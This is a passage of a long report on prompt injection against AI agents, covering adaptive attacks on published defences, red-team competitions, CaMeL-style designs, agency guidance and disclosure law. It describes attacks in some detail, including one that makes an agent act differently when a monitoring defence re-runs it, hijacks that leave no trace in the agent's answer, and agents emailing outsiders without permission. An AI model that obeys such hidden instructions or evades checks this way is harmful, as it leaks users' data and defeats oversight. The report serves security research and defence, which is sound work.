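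Clearer instructions helped in another of their tests, which involved no attacker. A colleague's email asked the agent to do two things, one the user had authorised and one that required writing to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider without permission in 34% of scenarios, but never did so when the user had said outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

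### Published defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so some of the strongest evidence that safeguards fail comes from the developers' own staff.

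Some of the 12 defences add wording that reminds the model of its task, some train the model on known attacks, some filter what it reads or writes, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. All their attacks repeated the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and using the best attempts to write better ones. In some tests, a program did this by reinforcement learning, by following the model's internal gradients or by having a language model rewrite earlier attempts. In others, people did it by hand.

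Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On the AgentDojo benchmark, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, which Google uses in Chrome, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

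The attack on a defence called MELON shows how attackers can adapt to a specific safeguard. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to instructions in the data rather than to the user. The researchers' search program, which had information about this method, found a text that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions whenever it was summarising. The agent then followed those instructions only in the first run, so MELON found no matching actions. This attack succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% for an attack made without information about MELON.

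More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them. This supports Anthropic's view in late 2025 that people were better at inventing attacks, although OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed human testers in one of the company's own comparisons.

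Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that many criminals lack, including large amounts of computing power and, when attacking filters, a confidence score after each attempt. They justify this by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. Their results don't give the success rate of attacks on any commercial agent, which would combine several safeguards and could block an account that keeps attacking. The results do show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will last.

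### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The public competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark measured how often people could hijack complete agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With repeated attempts, participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

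Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of them. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Many attacks got the agent to take the harmful action but failed to conceal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its answer also met the other conditions for a successful attack, chiefly concealment, giving an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the answer met those conditions in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. A careful reader of the agent's answers would catch some attacks and miss others, which weakens any safeguard that relies on users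 noticing suspicious behaviour. Most agents also keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

The researchers reran some of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on weaker models seldom succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that developers' methods of training models to follow instructions share a weakness.

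The researchers also warn against treating the rates as a measure of real-world security. Participants could see the conversation that preceded their attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A stranger who emails an agent usually knows neither. On the other hand, participants could not send follow-up messages, while a real attacker can send several.

### How convincing are the near-zero results of 2026?

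The models in these two studies are now old, and newer ones do much better. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people tried to get an email assistant to reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Willison concluded that developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

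The challenge involved one secret in one set-up, and most participants were probably amateurs. In Anthropic's own tests of the same model in a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in most scenarios when they had 200 tries. The challenge shows that a casual attacker is unlikely to get through a well-configured email agent, but it provides little evidence about professional attackers.

Anthropic made a stronger claim in August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans. It had paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the tool on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts on Anthropic's newest models succeeded, according to Willison. Zero successes in 72 independent scenarios is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%, by the calculation used earlier for browser tests.

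Later that month, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run a program that loaded a standard software component. The archive contained a malicious file with the same name as a part the component needs, so loading the component also ran that file. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

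One of Willison's readers pointed out that this was not a typical prompt injection, because Claude misjudged what a file would do rather than obeying a hidden instruction. Trajectory Labs' result and Rehberger's can therefore both be right. The distinction hardly matters, though, to a user whose computer is running malware, and Rehberger's attack is an example of what a test built around known injections can miss.

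### Designs that limit a hijacked agent

Even if models can always be deceived, developers can limit the harm that the models' mistakes cause. The best-known design for this is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It uses two models, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A "quarantined" model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), this software labels data from untrusted sources and checks the labels against security policies on which data may go where.

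In the inbox example, the plan would be to read the unread messages, summarise them and show the user the summary. The supplier's hidden lines could spoil the summary, but they couldn't add a step that emails the tax return, because the model that reads them doesn't write the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the supplier a document, the plan would include an email, and the policies would have to stop the attacker from choosing the document or the address.

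CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. But AgentDojo suits designs like CaMeL that plan everything in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. An agent asked to pay a particular bill, for instance, can plan from the start to read the bill and send the money.

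Li and colleagues built 60 harder tasks that require the agent to adapt and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before checkout. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that agents using CaMeL completed none. This result is probably close to the worst case, because the test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and the paper was presenting a rival defence. But the problem is real, since a strict plan blocks a shop's harmless instruction along with a criminal's.

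The protection also depends on the security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL in which every attack failed with the policies on, but the agent became far less useful. With the policies off, attacks often succeeded. In one case, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The agent wrote a plan that let it use any of its tools to carry out any instruction in the file, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

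*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested a subtler attack, in which text in an untrusted field corrupts the agent's reading of a trusted one. For example, an attacker might format part of an email's body to look like the name of a trusted sender. CaMeL's normal policies let through 23.1% of these attacks. Its strict mode stopped them all, because it also tracks when untrusted data affects which step the program takes next. The other defences tested each let through between 22.2% and 50.0%.

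Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it can't know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write one long program with a branch for each situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which is a fairly small overhead.

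The loss of usefulness was larger. Foerster and colleagues report that their agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. With one attempt, it falls to 28%. Both figures are shares of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the design. The quality of the planning model affected performance most, so stronger models may reduce the loss.

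Attackers could not make this agent do anything outside its plan, but they could influence which branch of the plan it took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan told the agent to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and it got past the extra checks they added. The damage depends on what the plan allows, and redirecting a payment is much harder than exploiting a routine click.

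Few researchers have tested designs like CaMeL against adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 earlier defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an adaptive attacker can always reuse the original attack. The lower rate therefore suggests either chance or an attacker that adapted badly. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers also had limited success against its design, in which the main agent sees only structured results from the parts that read untrusted text.

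Some results are less favourable. In *INFUSE* (2026), simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent did not measurably improve security, while a defence within the model did. The test covered only agents that run shell commands, and the simplified CaMeL left out the separation between the two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that CaMeL's guarantees can fail when several agents work together, even if each is secure by itself. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler filters.

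None of these designs stops an agent from paying the false invoice described earlier, because paying it follows the user's plan exactly. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems, including CaMeL, left essentially the same cases unsolved. This fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, since software can track where an account number came from, but the number's origin doesn't show whether the supplier is honest.

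Companies already use simpler limits of the same sort. Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already read. Willison recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the last of these permissions by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found on pages. Fixed rules can also contain mistakes, but a company can close a loophole like this completely, which it can't do with a model's tendency to accept what strangers tell it.

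### Is it enough to admit the weakness?

In August 2025, Anthropic published the results of 123 test cases for its Chrome extension. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, and 11.2% of the time with safeguards when Claude acted without asking for approval. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He also praised Anthropic for spending most of its announcement on the risks and called its approach the most "open-eyed" so far, but still thought it was doomed to fail.

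Willison had trouble imagining when such a product would be a good idea unless its protection was completely reliable, and did not think ordinary users could make sound decisions about the risk. Anthropic could answer that it didn't recommend the mode with the 11.2% rate and had limited the trial to 1,000 people. It has since reduced the rate a great deal, but Willison's objection applies to any rate above zero, and warning users doesn't help if they can't judge what the warning means for them.

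Bruce Schneier, who has praised recent progress on blocking specific attacks, describes a trade-off between speed, intelligence and security. The results for CaMeL illustrate it. An agent that follows a fixed plan is safer but can do less, and one that stops to ask the user is slower. On this view, a company that advertises a fast and capable agent has chosen to accept less security, and it should tell customers about that choice as well as the agent's weakness to manipulation.

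Johann Rehberger instead criticises companies for getting used to the danger. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison discussed in December 2025, takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for what happens when organisations ignore a safety rule, suffer no harm and gradually come to treat ignoring it as normal, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger argues that AI companies let unreliable models take serious actions and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

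A warning that comes with every new product but seldom delays its release can become a formality for the company and its customers. Ariel Fogel told a security conference that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them," according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The past year's record only partly supports Rehberger's complaint that companies relax because nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic widened access to its browser agent and reduced the number of approvals while still admitting that attacks could succeed, but it did so after the attack success rates it measured had fallen sharply. The complaint would be stronger against a company that had removed safeguards without publishing any such tests.

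### The case for publishing and releasing

The best argument for openness is that people can't fix or prepare for a weakness they don't know about. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could misuse their attack methods, but thought secrecy was more dangerous because developers would keep releasing defences that only appeared to work. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, gave British and American government institutes the full set, and published only 95 attacks, which had worked on an open model but on none of the commercial ones.

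When companies admit limits, critics can also check whether progress is real. Willison could object to the 11.2% rate only because Anthropic had published it. Critics can likewise assess OpenAI's Lockdown Mode because the company discloses its limits. This optional setting restricts the network requests ChatGPT can make, so that a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not stop injections from reaching the model. Willison welcomed the setting because it relies on fixed rules, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against someone determined to steal data.

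Defenders can also point out that real harm depends on an agent's exposure and permissions as well as its test results. One example is an early 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline, which used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a report with a hostile title could make the agent run commands. The agent didn't have the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have contained the damage. But it shared a storage area with another automated process that had the keys, and an attacker could use the shared storage to steal them.

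Khan had reported the flaw privately, but Cline was slow to act, and somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version. That version only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, so the harm was small. The case, which Willison described in March, supports the defenders' point that permissions matter as much as the model's resistance, but it also shows that a company can easily misjudge what its agent can reach.

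A third defence is that asking people to approve each action may be worse. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to use Claude Code and, partway through, replaced one ordinary request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, so people let through about eight times as many as it would have. An attacker would try to disguise such commands, but the test is still good evidence that constant approval requests are a poor safeguard.

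### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are factual, and better tests could settle them. The most important is whether a skilled attacker who can practise on a current product will still succeed. Trajectory Labs' zero and Rehberger's 80% don't answer this, because they measured different kinds of attack. A more useful test would give independent attackers full knowledge of the product, plenty of time and a free choice of method. Researchers also disagree about whether designs like CaMeL can become useful enough for everyday work. Foerster and colleagues expect better planning models to help, while Li and colleagues found that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for realistic tasks.

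Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Willison accepts Anthropic's finding that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do, and agrees that it is better than asking for approval every few steps. But Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safe enough to be the default by comparing it with a distracted human. Willison's comparison is with a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can't reach private files or the open internet whatever commands it runs, and he sees that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

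The right comparison depends on what the user stands to lose. Someone with a hobby project might reasonably accept a small chance of losing a day's work in return for an agent that needs little supervision. A hospital or payroll office has less reason to accept the risk, because a leak of its records would harm patients or employees who didn't choose the risk or read the warning.

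## What do security agencies and the law ask of these admissions?

Security agencies in Britain, the United States and allied countries agree with the companies that prompt injection has no complete fix, but their advice is stricter. They tell organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, which includes much of the work that companies sell agents for. The law is less strict, and as of December 2026, neither the EU's main technology laws nor those of California and New York specifically require a company to publish how often attackers can hijack an ordinary email or browser agent. Whether an admission protects the company that made it could depend on more general laws on advertising, defective products and securities, but no court or regulator is known to have applied these to an admission about prompt injection.

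### Advice to assume that the agent can be fooled

The December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited earlier for its comparison with SQL injection, is mainly advice for security staff. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in it. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges that the trickster lacks. The agent becomes one when the supplier's email gets it to open the user's tax folder. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fix a language model in the same way. He therefore advises developers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

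David C suggests estimating the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. If an agent can only label messages, the worst case is a mislabelled inbox, but if it can search files and send email, the attacker could steal every file in the account. This estimate doesn't depend on an attack success rate, so a customer can make it even when the developer has published nothing.

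David C also warns security teams that no product removes the risk, and advises them to beware of any vendor claiming to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors that understand how their product reduces the risk. By this standard, admitting a limit is a sign of competence. The article recommends recording what the agent does, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, and their failed attempts may show up as failed tool calls.

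SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

On 1 May 2026, CISA announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access and that they use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task could be dropped before giving it to an agent.

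One of its examples is an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers, with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

If businesses followed this advice literally, they could not use agents for much of what the developers advertise, such as using an employee's logins to work in internal dashboards. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies published it before the near-zero test results of the summer. But it is based mostly on what an agent can access, which better test results don't change.

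### What the US government has tested and asked

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, was testing agents before most of the companies' admissions. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact setup.

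CAISI's recommendation to look at each of an attacker's goals separately would still improve the figures companies publish, although the model it tested is long out of date. CAISI compared five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, or 80% when CAISI tried each of them 25 times, but these averages hid large differences between the goals. Getting the agent to run a malicious script, for example, worked often and made many other attacks possible. The company figures described earlier mostly separate results by surface rather than by goal, so a customer can't tell whether the successful attacks were trivial or ruinous.

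CAISI also helped analyse Gray Swan's public competition and receives data from it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not always harder to hijack. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

In January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked what documentation model developers should give to businesses that build agents on their models. It also asked which disclosures, "if made mandatory or public", could create new vulnerabilities, how companies could share such information securely, and how good the documentation for users was. These questions address the gap between a model's system card and the products built on it. But CAISI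 did not include any of them among the nine questions it asked respondents to prioritize if they were short of time.

NIST published a summary of the replies in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

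In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA followed with voluntary guidance, mostly about a different danger. It lists ten practices for handling incidents while companies train or test agents. The agencies ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and to share details of incidents and near misses with the government. By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

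The document's main definition is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's controls. This excludes prompt injection because, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action counts as instructed if the direction came from the operator or "any adversarial source". If an agent sends out a tax return because it followed a hidden instruction, that is not a control incident, though it may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

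The exclusion makes some sense, because the agencies wanted to address agents that depart from their task without being told to. An executive at the security firm Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves a blind spot for the organisations that agents harm. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction is hard to apply in practice. When an agent has just emailed a file to a stranger, investigators have to contain the damage and read the logs before they can tell whether it was following a hidden instruction, and therefore which definition applies.

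### Duties to publish or report

Lawmakers wrote most of the binding rules with other dangers in mind. The table shows what each one covers as of December 2026.

| Rule | Date | What companies must disclose | Does it reach prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Model limits, to businesses that build on it; for the most powerful models, test results and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Partly |
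| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original text; the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for most uses | Expected robustness and what may reduce it, to organisations using the system | Yes, but only for high-risk uses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to authorities and affected users | Probably, once criminals use an attack |
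| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, to the public; critical incidents, to the state | Only if the harm could be catastrophic |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Only if the harm could be catastrophic |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Outside audits, which are voluntary | Unclear |

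Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A tendency to obey hidden instructions is plainly a limitation. But the annex lists minimum contents such as the model's architecture, input formats and acceptable uses. It does not include attack success rates, so a developer could probably comply with a general warning about hidden instructions.

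Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act. The code lists four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". "Harmful manipulation" here means using a model to manipulate people, not manipulating an agent. An injection could matter under the code if it led an agent to attack a power network, but is unlikely to if it only led the agent to forward a tax return.

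Incident reporting under the Act could reach further, because serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and privacy is a fundamental right. A campaign that stole thousands of people's private files through their AI agents might qualify. But the report would go to officials, and the public might never see it.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring the disclosure of known limits. The provider of such a system must state in its instructions the level of robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could lower that level. It must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. In David C's article, a candidate hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The maker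 of that system would have to describe the weakness to employers once the rules apply. The developer of a general-purpose browser agent would normally have no such duty.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including browsers, browser extensions and coding tools that people install. Its coverage of agents that run only on a company's website is less clear, because the Act covers online services mainly when an installed product depends on them. Since September, a manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

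The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than the CVE rules described earlier and could include a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. But the duty to report begins only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness. The demonstrations by Rehberger and Guan would not have triggered this duty, since neither was malicious. The unauthorised release of Cline early in 2026 might have, had the duty existed then. It is also unclear whether a company must file a new report each time criminals find another wording for an attack, or only when they find a new way into the product.

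From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this would ban any browser agent whose maker admits that injections still sometimes work. Manufacturers can reply that the requirement applies on the basis of a risk assessment, so a small remaining risk that they have assessed and limited does not make a product illegal. This reading is probably more workable, because the literal one would punish companies for admitting what is true of all their competitors. No court has decided which reading is correct, and the wording gives companies a reason to describe injection as a general property of language models rather than a vulnerability in their own product.

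California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security, but have to explain what they left out in general terms. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few hijacked agents could cause that much harm. In the earlier example of one message that hijacks 50,000 mailboxes, the average loss would have to exceed

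$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $20,000

per victim, and a court would have to treat all the thefts as one incident. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerated an ordinary email agent's resistance to injection would probably not violate it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and as later amended it uses similar thresholds. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company could comply with both laws without publishing a figure for prompt injection.

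Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover the security of agents, auditors could check the companies' injection tests, which none of the laws above clearly requires. Customers would benefit only if the companies or their auditors published the findings.

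### Security claims under consumer law

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, whether or not an AI-specific law applies. Under the FTC's policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

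An honest admission helps a company here, because it is hard to mislead people about a danger while describing it clearly. Its placement also matters, because the FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline. Suppose a company claimed on its launch page that an agent blocks all prompt injections, but admitted on a help page that some get through. Most customers would see only the launch page, so the admission would be a weak defence.

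A company that cites a test must have the evidence it claims to have. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developer had trained it mainly on academic writing. A published attack success rate could be similarly misleading if the company didn't say what kind of attack it tested. For example, Anthropic published a result in July 2026 for coding attacks on Claude Opus 5, and Gray Swan's stronger attacker then succeeded in most of its attempts. If Anthropic had kept advertising the first result without mentioning the second, the omission might well have been deceptive. Anthropic published both, which made a deception claim much harder to bring.

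Vague praise is legally safer for companies than specific claims, because US law tolerates "puffery", meaning boasts too general for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Microsoft's description of Windows 11 as the most secure version of Windows ever might count as puffery, or as a comparison that Microsoft has to support. A precise attack success rate is easier to challenge than either, so the law can put careful companies at a disadvantage. A company's best protection is to publish the test conditions with the rate.

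The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company has told the truth. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A warning therefore helps the company only if people can act on it. Users can follow a warning not to connect work accounts, but a warning to watch for suspicious behaviour is less helpful if the attack leaves no sign in the agent's answer, as with many attacks in Gray Swan's competition. The FTC is not known to have brought a case of either type over prompt injection.

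### Product liability and the duty to warn

If an agent harms someone, an admission could become evidence in a lawsuit. US product liability is mainly state law, and courts commonly recognise three grounds for a claim: the maker built the product wrongly, chose an unsafe design, or failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the design of its app, but the parties settled before trial.

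An admission is most useful to a company when it has to defend against a claim that it failed to warn users. The warning has to be specific enough for users to reduce the danger, so "AI can make mistakes" would protect the company less than a statement that an email can make the agent send out private files. The statement that no browser agent is immune falls somewhere between the two.

The same admission can hurt the company in a claim about design. It shows that the company knew of the danger and could foresee that criminals would exploit it, which makes it harder for the company to put all the blame on the criminal. In many states, the injured person must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. Meta's Rule of Two and designs like CaMeL are examples, though the company could answer that such designs make the agent much less useful. The *Restatement (Third)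 of Torts*, a widely used statement of American law, says that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

Government advice could also help a court decide what a careful company would have done. The National Law Review predicts that the voluntary October practices will become a benchmark for reasonableness. If that is right, courts might use the stricter May guidance the same way in a case about a hijacked agent, though it is also voluntary. A customer who gave an agent unrestricted access to a payroll system against that guidance might find it harder to blame the developer.

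Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't prove fault by pointing to safety measures that a company took after the harm. This lets companies fix a product without seeming to admit fault. The rule doesn't cover warnings published before the harm, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements from 2025 could be evidence of what they knew when an agent was hijacked in 2026.

Many victims would also have trouble suing because American product liability generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. Someone whose agent paid a false invoice would probably have to rely on a contract or consumer law instead. No US court is known to have decided whether a published warning about prompt injection protects an agent's developer from liability.

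The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles some of these questions. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured individual must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts must consider the product's cybersecurity, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability merely because a criminal also contributed to the harm.

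An admission offers little protection under the directive. Its preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because products are judged by the safety the public is entitled to expect. Companies also can't exclude this liability in their terms of use. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. After years of public statements about prompt injection, no developer could plausibly use that defence for the general weakness.

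The company could still argue that an agent is not defective just because it is imperfect. People may not be entitled to expect complete resistance to manipulation when no developer can offer it, though they may be entitled to expect an agent to ask before deleting a mailbox. The attack success rate and the default permissions the developer chose would both matter to this argument.

The directive also limits the harms that count to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. If an injection made an agent delete family photographs, as one made Claude delete emails in Anthropic's 2025 test, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive would not cover the theft of a tax return, because the data still exist and a loss of privacy or money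 is not enough by itself. The victim might still have a claim under data protection law.

### What a company must tell investors

Securities law protects investors rather than users, but it gives companies the strongest reason to describe their risks in full. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. US law requires this document before a company first sells its shares to the public. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, or leaves out a fact that investors needed, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

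Anthropic's filing includes risk factors, the section where a company describes what could go wrong. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports the company's warning that agents working for hours or days could "delete or modify data" and complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". NDTV Profit also reports a warning that the company's classifiers and monitoring may become outdated or that someone may disable them by accident. According to CBS News, Anthropic also tells investors that it could be sued over harm its models cause.

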